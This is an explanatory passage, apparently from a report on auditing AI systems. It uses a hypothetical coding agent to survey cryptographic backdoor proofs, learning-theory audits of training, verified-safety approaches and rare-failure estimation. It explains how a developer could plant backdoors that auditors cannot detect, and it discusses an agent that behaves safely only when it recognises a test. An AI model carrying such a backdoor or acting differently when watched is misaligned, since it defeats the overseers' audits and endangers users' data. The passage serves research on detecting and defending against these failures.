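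Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such backdoors can exist in two forms. The first uses a digital signature, a code only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The contractor adds a signature checker to the model. The checker reads part of each input as a message and another as a signature, and if the signature is valid, it overrides the model's output. An auditor who tries billions of inputs will almost certainly never produce a valid signature by chance.

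The second form hides the backdoor in the random numbers that some training methods use to set a network's first layer. The contractor replaces them with numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern, then trains the model honestly on the bank's data. Adding the secret pattern to any input reverses the model's decision.

| | Signature backdoor | Random-number backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered by the proof | Any classifier | Certain networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights |
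| What the auditor can examine without detecting it | Inputs and outputs | Inputs, outputs, all the weights and the training data |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse | Certain lattice problems are hard or, for a second type of network, finding a sparse pattern in noisy data is hard |
| What an outsider learns from one triggered input | Nothing that helps to make another | How to trigger the backdoor on any input |

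In both cases, "undetectable" means that no polynomial-time method can find the backdoor. A polynomial-time method is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which is how cryptographers usually define an efficient algorithm. An auditor with unlimited computing power could find either backdoor.

The white-box proof is the more alarming of the two, but it covers much simpler networks than a language model, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether that backdoor would survive further training. A signature backdoor can work in much larger models, but the basic version does not hide the checker from someone who inspects the weights. If their cryptographic assumptions are true, the proofs rule out any general test that is guaranteed to find every backdoor in every model. Neither proof shows that a contractor could hide a backdoor in a modern coding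 agent from a white-box auditor.

### Do the recent AI results in mathematics weaken the proofs?

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard some problems are for computers. Under the hypothesis, the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions.

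The new algorithms are only slightly faster than that. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) gives a running time of 2^O(n/√log n). If we ignore constants, a problem with a million variables would take about 2^224,000 steps instead of 2^1,000,000, which is still infeasible. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) finds that, once constants are included, algorithms of this type bring no gain for general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables.

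The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis leaves the proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues intact. Those proofs assume instead that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve certain problems, and the new algorithms take far longer than polynomial time. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, argue that a slightly weaker hypothesis remains plausible, under which 3-SAT would still be far too hard for any polynomial-time algorithm. Still, the refutation shows that an assumption can be standard for decades and turn out to be false.

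The following month, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks some lattice problems, the family of problems the random-number backdoor is based on. The algorithm would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of the four researchers who developed the backdoor proofs, told NPR that the attack was "very, very theoretical".

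The attack also applies to structured lattices, whose regular pattern makes encryption more efficient. The backdoor proof relies on arbitrary lattices, which need not have one. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that three companion papers increased Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices. Based on published work, the proof's assumption therefore looks about as safe as before. Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have also made unpublished cryptographic advances. Outsiders cannot judge what those mean for the backdoor proofs.

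If someone did find a fast way to solve these lattice problems, auditors could use it to detect this type of backdoor, though it would be bad for encryption.

### What an auditor can still do

The proofs assume that the person who plants the backdoor controls the model's weights or the random numbers used in training. An outsider who can only add bad examples to the training data is in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If a model can learn to recognise the trigger from those examples, an auditor can train another model to do the same. If the trigger is too complex to learn, the attack fails.

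Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For a simple secret rule, the backdoored models recognised triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the auditor's reconstruction was 85% to 93% accurate. For a rule designed to be hard to learn, both were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing.

The auditor needs about as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including examples of the trigger, which an auditor lacks when a model has passed every test. An existing tool produced good enough examples when the trigger was a combination of up to about eight phrases, but mostly failed with ten. The method is therefore most promising after an incident, when the company has some triggered inputs and wants to know what else would set off the same behaviour.

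If the auditor doesn't trust the developer, checking the training process is more reliable than searching the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues point to cryptographic methods that let a developer prove it ran the agreed training algorithm correctly. The auditor would also have to supply the random numbers or verify their source, because the second backdoor can be planted by tampering with those numbers alone. These proofs take considerably more computation than the training. Both sides must also agree on the algorithm in advance, which is difficult for a company that keeps adjusting its training methods.

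Further training may not damage a backdoor that nobody can find. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a malicious developer can build a network that gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't change at all. Another defence is to add random noise to each input and average the model's answers, which removes the effect of small secret changes to the input. This works only if the auditor knows roughly how large those changes are. It also suits images or loan amounts much better than source code, where one wrong character can break a program.

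The company can also limit the damage without finding the backdoor. If the coding agent has no permission to delete a live database, a secret input cannot give it that permission.

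## Using a theory of learning to audit the training process

Two coding agents could both finish 3,000 test tasks without a destructive action, one because it learned to ask before deleting anything and the other because it learned to recognise test databases. They would score the same, but training would have built different structures inside their networks. **Developmental interpretability** is a research programme on how such structures form during training. Its researchers want to find when the structures change, so that auditors know which checkpoints to examine closely.

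### Who pursues it, and what they hope to claim

Timaeus, a research organisation launched in October 2023, has done much of this work. It aims to explain how training data gives rise to a model's behaviour, and at its launch it also hoped to create "understanding-based evals". In June 2026, some of its researchers joined members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team to found Resolution, a nonprofit for theoretical and experimental work on alignment. A month later, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Of this, $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

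Resolution wants principled reasons to expect that a model which behaves well in training and tests will also behave well in situations its developers can't easily control. In the coding agent's safety case, such reasons would support the sub-claim that the agent behaves the same way in tests and in use. Resolution does not expect this theory of learning to be enough by itself, because it might show when to intervene in training but not what behaviour to aim for. Resolution is therefore also interested in other approaches, such as heuristic arguments for estimating how often a model does something rare.

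### How much room a solution has

The mathematics comes from **singular learning theory**, which Sumio Watanabe founded. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts its training data. In a neural network, many different settings of the weights give almost the same loss. The theory concerns how much of the space of weights around a good setting has a loss within some tolerance ε of the minimum.

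Suppose a model has a single weight, w, whose best value is 0. If the loss is w², it is at most ε when w is between −√ε and √ε, a range of width 2√ε. If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4).

| Tolerance ε | Width for loss w² | Width for loss w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

Each time the tolerance falls by a factor of 100, the range for w² shrinks tenfold, while the range for w⁴ shrinks only about threefold. The **learning coefficient**, λ, is the exponent that describes this shrinkage. In these examples, the width of the range is proportional to ε^λ, where ε is the tolerance, so λ is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds 0 to λ. If the loss were 100w², the range would be ten times narrower than for w² at every tolerance, but λ would still be 1/2.

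With more weights, the ranges become areas and volumes. If each of d weights independently adds a term like w² to the loss, λ is d/2. But weights can also compensate for each other. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a loss of (u + v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the settings with low loss form a long strip, and λ is 1/2 instead of the 1 that two independent weights would give. Weights in neural networks can compensate for each other in a great many ways. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes λ as a measure of effective complexity. When λ is low, many nearby settings work about equally well.

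The general formula for small tolerances is V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1), where c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity, which is 1 in all the examples above. When researchers consider only the settings near one solution, they call λ the **local learning coefficient**.

### Why learning might jump

The theory concerns a Bayesian learner, which starts with some probability on every possible setting of the weights and shifts it towards settings that predict the data well. A whole region of settings can attract probability because its predictions are good or because it is large. After n examples, the region with the lowest **free energy** gets the most. Watanabe's formula for it is

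F = n · (loss) + λ · log n − (m − 1) · log log n + smaller terms.

For example, one region might correspond to a simple rule with a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, and another to a complicated rule with a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 30. If m is 1 and we ignore the smaller terms, the free energies after 10,000 examples are about 5,092 and 5,176, so the learner favours the simple rule. After 40,000 examples they are about 20,106 and 19,918, so it favours the complicated one. The switch happens abruptly at about 19,800 examples. Roughly 1,100 examples later, the complicated rule is already more than 20,000 times as probable as the simple one.

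If ordinary training worked like this, an auditor would have good reason to look for such switches. A coding agent could switch from one way of handling databases to another within a short stretch of training, and tests run just before the switch would be a poor guide to its behaviour just after.

### Estimating the coefficient at a checkpoint

Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a network with millions of weights, so researchers sample altered copies of a checkpoint. Starting from its weights, an algorithm takes many small steps that combine a push towards lower loss, random noise and a pull back towards the checkpoint. The estimate is

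λ ≈ nβ × (average loss of the copies − loss of the checkpoint).

The number nβ controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. Without the pull back, the method gives exactly the right answer in the one-weight examples. If nβ is 1,000, the copies' average loss is 0.0005 above the minimum for w² and 0.00025 above it for w⁴, and multiplying by nβ gives estimates of 0.5 and 0.25. In a real network, the copies' loss rises more when there is less room around the checkpoint, so the estimate is higher.

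### Stages in small models

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied this to a language model with about 3 million parameters. The researchers estimated the coefficient at checkpoints throughout training and put a stage boundary wherever the curve briefly flattened, which gave five stages. In the first two, the model learned which tokens tend to follow each other and then longer common phrases. In the third and fourth, it developed attention heads, components that draw on earlier parts of the text, which together let it continue a pattern it had already seen there. In the fifth, the model stabilized.

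A second model, with about 50,000 parameters, also developed in stages. It had to infer a linear relationship from examples in its input. The learning coefficient showed the boundaries between stages clearly, but standard measures of curvature did not. Training from different random starting points gave similar stages.

Most of the stages coincided with a change that the researchers could interpret. However, they looked for these changes after drawing the stage boundaries, and anyone who checks enough measurements will probably find one that moved at about the right time. The evidence would be stronger if researchers used a boundary to predict a change that nobody had looked for yet.

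*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) measured a separate local learning coefficient for each attention head in a model by altering one head at a time. Heads that did the same job had similar curves over training, so an algorithm that grouped the curves by shape recovered the types of head that other methods had identified. Heads with low coefficients mostly followed simple procedures such as matching brackets, and those with high coefficients had memorised many phrases.

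The researchers also measured the coefficients on particular kinds of data. Two heads that continue repeated patterns had almost equal coefficients on general text, but one had a much higher coefficient on computer code, so they predicted that it specialised in patterns common in code. When they disabled each head in turn, the examples on which the model's performance dropped most without this head did contain more punctuation and special characters. An auditor of the coding agent could similarly measure coefficients on data about deletions to find components worth examining with other tools.

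### Tracing behaviour back to the training data

Later work measures how each training example affects behaviour, a quantity called the example's **susceptibility**. Researchers again sample altered copies of a checkpoint and record each copy's loss on one training example and on a benchmark. If copies that do better on the example also tend to do better on the benchmark, giving the example more weight in training should improve the benchmark loss. The susceptibility is −Cov(φ, ℓ − L), where φ is the benchmark loss, ℓ the loss on the example and L the average training loss. A negative value means more weight on the example should lower the benchmark loss.

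Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, used this to correct a reward model, which scores answers and so helps determine what reinforcement learning teaches. The model, based on Google's Gemma 2 9B, was biased towards long, heavily formatted answers. They calculated susceptibilities for 74,508 training examples, each a pair of answers with one marked as better, and worked out which example weights should remove the bias. They then retrained the reward model on the reweighted data. Its accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on comparisons where the worse answer looked more impressive, but fell by 14 points where the better answer did, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

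The correction had a serious side effect, lowering the reward model's accuracy by 44 points on some questions that a model should answer instead of refusing. The researchers traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal had lost to a much longer answer. The correction had given these pairs less weight, apparently in part because the longer answer was the right one. When the researchers restored the pairs' normal weights and trained again, the drop shrank to 13 points. This is probably the programme's most useful result for auditors so far, because the researchers traced a bad behaviour to a suspected cause in the data and then tested that cause.

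The same weights, without new measurements, improved accuracy on the misleading comparisons by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one. In Llama 3.1 8B, which is from a different family, the gain was only 2.8 points. A developer could therefore measure a small model and use the result on a larger one in the same family, but should be careful about reusing it in other families. The original calculation took about 2,000 hours of computing on advanced chips.

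### Do the estimates hold up in larger models?

When it started, Timaeus was unsure whether anyone could estimate the theory's main quantities at sufficient scale. It later reported extending key techniques to models with billions of parameters. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated the coefficient for open Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The 9-billion-parameter reward model is larger, though much smaller than frontier models.

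Urdshals and colleagues compared the estimates with how far they could compress each checkpoint before its loss rose by 0.5. A solution with more room around it should tolerate more rounding of its weights, and checkpoints with lower coefficients did. The relationship was nearly linear over much of training. This supports the estimates, but the coefficients generally rose and the checkpoints became harder to compress as training went on, so part of the agreement may just reflect that later checkpoints had learned more.

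The same paper acknowledges that neural networks do not meet all the mathematical conditions under which the sampling method is known to work, and that the result depends on nβ, although in theory it should not. It also calls its estimates unrealistic, since they are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters. With its setting of nβ = 30, an estimate of 100 means the sampled copies had an average loss about 3.3 above the checkpoint's. That is more than six times the loss increase the researchers tolerated in their compression tests, so the copies were probably no longer close to the solution they were supposed to describe.

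Proponents reply that auditors mostly need comparisons. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues trust the order of the estimates for different heads more than the values themselves, and Urdshals and colleagues compare checkpoints of one model using identical settings. These comparisons are reasonable if the errors stay about the same throughout training, but nobody has established that they do.

Ji and colleagues ran the most direct test so far, examining Pythia-1B at all 154 public checkpoints. Without using the theory, they first altered parts of the network to identify 26 components that help it match brackets. They then measured the geometry of the loss around all 144 model components.

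Standard sampling moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When the researchers held the sampled copies of the model close enough to the checkpoint to prevent this, the standard estimate reflected only the pull towards the checkpoint. They therefore built a method that stayed where the predictions were nearly the same. There, ordinary curvature explained almost the whole result, and at one setting the correction for other shapes was typically 0.03% of the estimate. So the difference between w² and w⁴, which is much of the reason for using singular learning theory, hardly mattered.

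Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in a component's total curvature tended to accompany changes in how much the model relied on it, with a median correlation of 0.51. But the correlation with the typical change across all components was almost as high, at 0.50. An auditor could therefore use total curvature to notice that the model was changing, but would have trouble telling which part was responsible. Another measure, which roughly counts the directions in which a component can't move freely, was more specific to each component, but it barely tracked the growing importance of the bracket-matching components, with a correlation of 0.09.

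At the final checkpoint, a learning-coefficient estimate ranked the components in roughly the same order as the effect of disabling them, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified the relevant components, and a coding agent's real work is much more like this case.

### Predicting dispositions from the training record

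A 2026 research agenda aims to predict a model's dispositions, such as its goals and preferences, from information about its training, rather than measure the geometry around a checkpoint. The same good behaviour can come from different motives, which may lead to different behaviour in a new situation. Knowing what each stage of training rewarded might help an auditor work out which motives are more likely.

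The agenda depends on four assumptions:

1. A model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations has some structure and is not arbitrary.
2. A few interpretable quantities, such as how much the model values different goals, can describe that structure.
3. Researchers can predict how these quantities develop from training information alone, without testing the trained model or looking inside it.
4. Relationships learned from similar AI systems also hold for new training procedures and new situations.

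The researchers tried this with small agents in mazes. They trained each agent to reach one kind of object, such as a black plus, and then another, such as a red circle. They offered the trained agent choices between two objects from a set of 24 combinations of shape and colour. For example, agents trained on red diamonds often went for other red objects. Twenty-four scores, one for each combination, described the agents' preferences well across all 276 possible pairs. The researchers could also predict these scores from the training sequence, including for sequences they had not used for fitting.

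This is encouraging, but the setting was simple and the researchers knew in advance to consider shape and colour. With a coding agent, they would have to discover whether training had taught it to respect owners, avoid irreversible commands or please whoever grades its work. The third and fourth assumptions are the ones that would let a developer predict a new model's dispositions before training it, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody has directly demonstrated them in language models.

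A company could test the idea by training 30 small coding agents, varying the share of tasks in which the training system restores deleted databases. It could then use 20 of the agents to fit a rule that predicts from this share how often an agent deletes without asking. If the rule failed on the other ten, the company would have no good reason to trust it for the full-size agent.

### Would a transition reveal a dangerous change?

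The boundaries in the experiments above mark harmless developments such as learning phrases, not the point at which a model became deceptive or destructive. A sharp change in the coefficient could mean that the agent has learned a new programming language, while a dangerous habit with databases might affect so few tasks that the coefficient for the whole model hardly changes. The term "phase transition" can also mislead. A commenter on Timaeus's announcement objected that people often use it for any S-shaped loss curve, even though the shape doesn't show what mechanism produced it.

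The programme's researchers mostly claim only that transitions show where to look. If a training run saved 4,000 checkpoints and the curve had 20 boundaries, an auditor could examine the checkpoints on either side of each boundary, 40 in all, instead of all 4,000. The auditor would still have to do the database tests and read the transcripts, and would miss anything that developed between boundaries.

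Supporters reply that slow changes are less of a problem, because anyone watching the model can see where it is heading, whereas a sudden change makes earlier trends useless. This is true of behaviour that someone is already measuring. But if the coding agent slowly gets better at recognising tests, its measured rate of destructive actions might even fall.

### From Bayesian learning to ordinary training

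The free-energy formula describes a learner that weighs all possible settings at once. Ordinary training follows a single path through them, which depends on the starting point, the order of the data and the size of each step. Training could stay with the simple rule in the earlier example long after 19,800 examples because no easy path leads to the complicated rule.

Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand the general connection between Bayesian learning, which the theory describes, and ordinary training. They point to earlier experiments with small autoencoders (networks that learn to compress and reconstruct their inputs), in which both kinds of learning switched rapidly between solutions and the estimated learning coefficient changed at the same time. Proponents also argue that the same loss landscape shapes both processes. This is a good reason to look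 for transitions in ordinary training, but the theory does not guarantee them.

*Patterning* (2026) explains that when two solutions have the same loss, Bayesian learning prefers the one with the lower coefficient. An auditor would therefore like to know whether "always ask before deleting" has a lower coefficient than "ask only during tests". The second rule seems more complicated because it requires recognising tests, but a model that already recognises them for other reasons might need little more to follow it. No current method can determine which rule has the lower coefficient in a real coding agent.

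The theory is currently weakest for reinforcement learning, the part of training that worries the coding company most. The standard theory assumes that the learner sees independent examples from a fixed source, but a coding agent in reinforcement learning produces its own attempts, so the data change as it learns. Urdshals and colleagues say that their framework does not yet explain what models gain from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Work on this has started, and the paper list of the Developmental Interpretability research community includes a January 2026 paper by Elliott and colleagues on stages in reinforcement learning.

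### After fine-tuning

If a bank fine-tunes the agent on its own repositories, the old coefficient still describes the old weights on the old data. It does not limit how much the agent's behaviour can change. Urdshals and colleagues note that in models of this kind, even a small change in the data can drastically change the shape of the loss landscape. The theory therefore gives a reason to distrust measurements made before fine-tuning, including those of the coefficient itself.

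The bank could estimate the coefficient again. This would be practical for a model the size of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, for which one estimate took about 3.5 hours on a single chip. If a few components changed much more than the rest on tasks involving deletions, an auditor could start with those. But a similar coefficient before and after would not mean that the agent behaved similarly, since two quite different solutions can have the same coefficient.

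Susceptibilities might be more useful because the bank could calculate them before fine-tuning. The bank could use them to find the training examples most likely to make the agent careless with databases, and remove those examples or examine them first. Susceptibilities would be much less reliable for predicting the size of the effect. The calculation assumes small changes to the data, and the changes in *Patterning in Practice* were far too large for that assumption to be safe. Those changes still pushed the reward model in the intended direction, but *Patterning in Practice* describes this as an experimental finding that the theory does not guarantee. Even if the bank learned that 500 of its examples encourage deletions, it would still have to rerun the test tasks to find out whether the agent stays below 1 in 1,000.

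## Proofs and estimates about a trained model

A proof covers every case that fits its assumptions, including tasks that nobody has run. If the coding company could prove that its agent never deletes a live database without permission, it would not matter whether the 3,000 test tasks had missed the trigger. Nobody has such a proof for a large language model. Several research programmes are trying to get as close to one as possible. They differ mainly in whether they aim to prove something about the agent's effect on its surroundings, the software around the agent, or the network itself.

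### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "guaranteed safe AI" for approaches that combine three components. A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable. A **verifier** provides a proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

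For the coding agent, the world model might describe a customer's databases, backups and permissions, and what each command does to them. The specification might require that every record remain recoverable after a task unless the user confirmed its deletion. Before the agent could run a script that restructures a database, the verifier would have to find a proof that the script meets this requirement. This could work even if nobody understands how the agent chose the script, because the verifier does not need to examine the network.

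Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10. A standard set of test tasks is at level 2, and an automated search that adapts to the model's responses, such as OpenAI's auditor agents, is at about level 4. Only levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees. At level 8, the verifier can calculate how much it has left uncovered after a finite run. At level 9, it proves a limit on the probability of failure, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for people to read.

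The physical world may be too complicated to model accurately enough for a safety proof to be reliable. If the world model assumes that backups work, but the backup server has been failing for a month, the agent can destroy a customer's data with a script that the verifier correctly proved safe under that assumption.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong about each command with a probability of at most ε, a script of n commands that is safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With an ε of 1 in 10,000 and a script of 50 commands, that probability is 99.5%, which still allows up to 5 failures in 1,000 tasks. To guarantee the company's limit of 1 failure in 1,000 tasks, ε would have to be about 1 in 50,000.

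Someone would also have to establish that figure. By the calculation for clean runs, this takes about 150,000 commands without a modelling error, the same number as in 3,000 tasks of 50 commands each. The proof therefore saves no testing the first time, but it does later, because the company can test its model of the commands without the agent and reuse that model for every new checkpoint.

They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is plausible, but an auditor cannot check an accurate model that exists only in a network's weights. Even an accurate model would not be enough to ensure safety. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, warns that errors in observation, memory or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions and persist through updates.

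A more convincing reply is that many useful guarantees require modelling only a small part of the world. Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers, whose operating conditions they know or control. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest other limited targets, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. People are hard to predict, but the world model can include a range of possible behaviours, and the proof must then cover all of them. A proof about the coding agent could cover users who confirm a deletion, refuse it or never answer. Proving that the agent did what the user wanted would be hard, because nobody knows how to write that down formally.

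The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funding body, has been testing these ideas in a £59 million programme that Dalrymple originally led. The programme's plans have changed a great deal. ARIA cancelled a competition to fund specialised AI for it because, as Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities.

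Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million for that work to tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann, who now directs the programme, also thinks countries are less likely to agree in time to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers", an original aim of the programme. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency has dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects instead. The programme ends in 2027.

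In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple compared unsafe AI to uranium, which engineers can use inside a containment vessel. The AI stays in the container and produces software together with a proof about that software, and people deploy only the software. He does not describe the goal as proving the AI itself safe. Others want guarantees for agents that keep adapting. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a verifiable world model as they interact with their surroundings, but this is mostly a research vision for now.

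### What the software proofs cover

Proofs about ordinary software have advanced much faster. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification firm, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). Such work used to be slow. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years by Anthropic's account.

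РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes how Claude turned the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs, into mathematical specifications. Claude then wrote proofs that 239 entry points, the places where a test calls a library, would not lead to crashes under stated conditions. A separate program called Rocq checked the proofs, so nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning. The proofs are about the compiled machine code, so a compiler error could not make them irrelevant.

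Claude also found bugs that ordinary tests had missed for years. One of them, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Claude repaired such bugs and wrote new proofs for the repaired code. The guarantees apply only to single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors in a simulated Linux environment, and only to the properties and inputs that each proof specifies.

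None of this is a proof about how Claude behaves. A developer could also prove that the program multiplying a language model's weights never crashes or reads the wrong part of memory. That proof would hold whether or not an agent running on the model asks before deleting a database, because that behavior depends on the weights.

The coding company could still benefit from software proofs. Suppose every deletion has to pass through a small program that checks for the user's confirmation. The company could prove that no sequence of commands gets past this program without that confirmation, which would greatly strengthen a safeguards argument. But Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that someone has to write the specification first, and that verified software can still behave unexpectedly because designers can't anticipate everything. If the specification covers the delete command but not a command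 that overwrites every record with blanks, the customer can still lose the data even though the proof is correct.

### Compact proofs about small networks

Auditors can also prove some things about a network's learned behaviour, because the network is a mathematical function with known weights. The simplest way is to run the network on every possible input. If a model picks the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64^4 possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, and a computer can check them all. A coding agent has far too many possible inputs for this method.

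In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten the proof by using an understanding of the network. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to find the largest number in a list. Such a model can do this by attending most to the largest number and copying it to the output. A proof can use this explanation to check inputs in groups, such as all lists that share a largest number and a final number. For lists of four numbers, there are at most 4,096 such groups.

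Handling lists in groups saves computation but can weaken the guarantee. For each group, the proof has to use the worst case for the numbers left unchecked. If the model might fail on one list in a group, the proof may have to count the whole group as failures, and the guaranteed accuracy is then lower than the model's true accuracy. In this work, a proof's length is essentially the amount of computation needed to check it, and its tightness is how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy.

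Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and explanations that matched the model more faithfully gave tighter guarantees. This gives auditors a way to score explanations beyond the toy task. For example, they could score an explanation of why the coding agent asks for permission by how much it shortens a proof that the agent will ask.

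The main obstacle was noise, the many small effects that remain after researchers have explained the main mechanism and that follow no obvious pattern. Suppose the right answer is ahead by 0.5, and 100 of these effects each raise or lower its score by 0.01. If the directions are random, the effects overturn the answer about 3 times in 10 million. But a proof that uses only the size of each effect has to allow for all 100 lowering the score, by a total of 1, so it cannot guarantee the answer. A larger network has more layers in which such errors can accumulate.

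Compact proofs also need a detailed account of how the network works, and two leading interpretability teams have moved away from seeking complete accounts. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's team announced that it was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic. That team had long aimed to understand a network's mechanisms fully, by breaking it into interpretable components and describing how they interact. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

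Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving more tractable. Anthropic already runs production monitors built on such translation tools, though the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Difficulty was only part of the reason Anthropic shifted from full explanation to translation. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, so monitors that read only the text may miss more. Anthropic also needs interpretability to investigate incidents. The shift is therefore good evidence that compact proofs for frontier models are far off, but weaker evidence that they are impossible.

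### Estimating rare outputs without sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, wants to treat the leftover effects as random unless someone finds a reason not to. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, call such arguments heuristic. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the example of estimating how often 0 appears among the digits of π. With no known pattern in the digits, the best guess is one in ten. Unlike a proof, this estimate may change if someone discovers a pattern.

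A **heuristic explanation** of a network would yield an estimate of its behaviour from its weights and a description of its inputs. One advantage over most interpretability methods is that people would not have to understand the explanation. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explains why this approach is appealing for rare failures, which take the most samples to measure, when an estimate based on the network's structure might need no samples.

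Suppose, for example, that the coding agent deletes a database whenever an internal score exceeds 4.5. The score is the sum of 100 contributions from different features of the task, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 0.01. If the contributions are independent, the score has a variance of 1 and roughly follows a standard bell curve, so it exceeds 4.5 on about 1 in 290,000 tasks. An auditor who ran 3,000 random tasks would have a 1% chance of seeing even one deletion.

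Now suppose someone notices a correlation of 0.01 between any two contributions. There are so many pairs that these small correlations together raise the variance from 1 to 1.99. The estimate becomes about 1 in 1,400, which is 200 times as high. A heuristic estimate can therefore be badly wrong if it leaves out a weak pattern that involves many parts of the network, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the omission.

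*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple type of network. The algorithm starts with the distribution of inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, without running any inputs through the network. It tracks **cumulants**, numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances like those in the example, and higher-order cumulants describe how the distribution differs from a bell curve. Tracking higher orders gives better estimates in sufficiently wide networks but takes more computation.

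They tested it on networks with random weights, 256 units wide:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Average output, 2 hidden layers | About 1,000 times better than sampling |
| Average output, 4 hidden layers | About 10 to 100 times better |
| Average output, 8 hidden layers | Worse than sampling when the algorithm tracked fourth-order cumulants |
| Probability of a rare output, 4 hidden layers | Typical error under 30% for probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 |

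The first three rows compare mean squared error for the same amount of computation. For the rare outputs, the algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero when the probability is below 1 in 5,695. The algorithm beat the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than this threshold. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithm often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers had not optimised it for the hardware.

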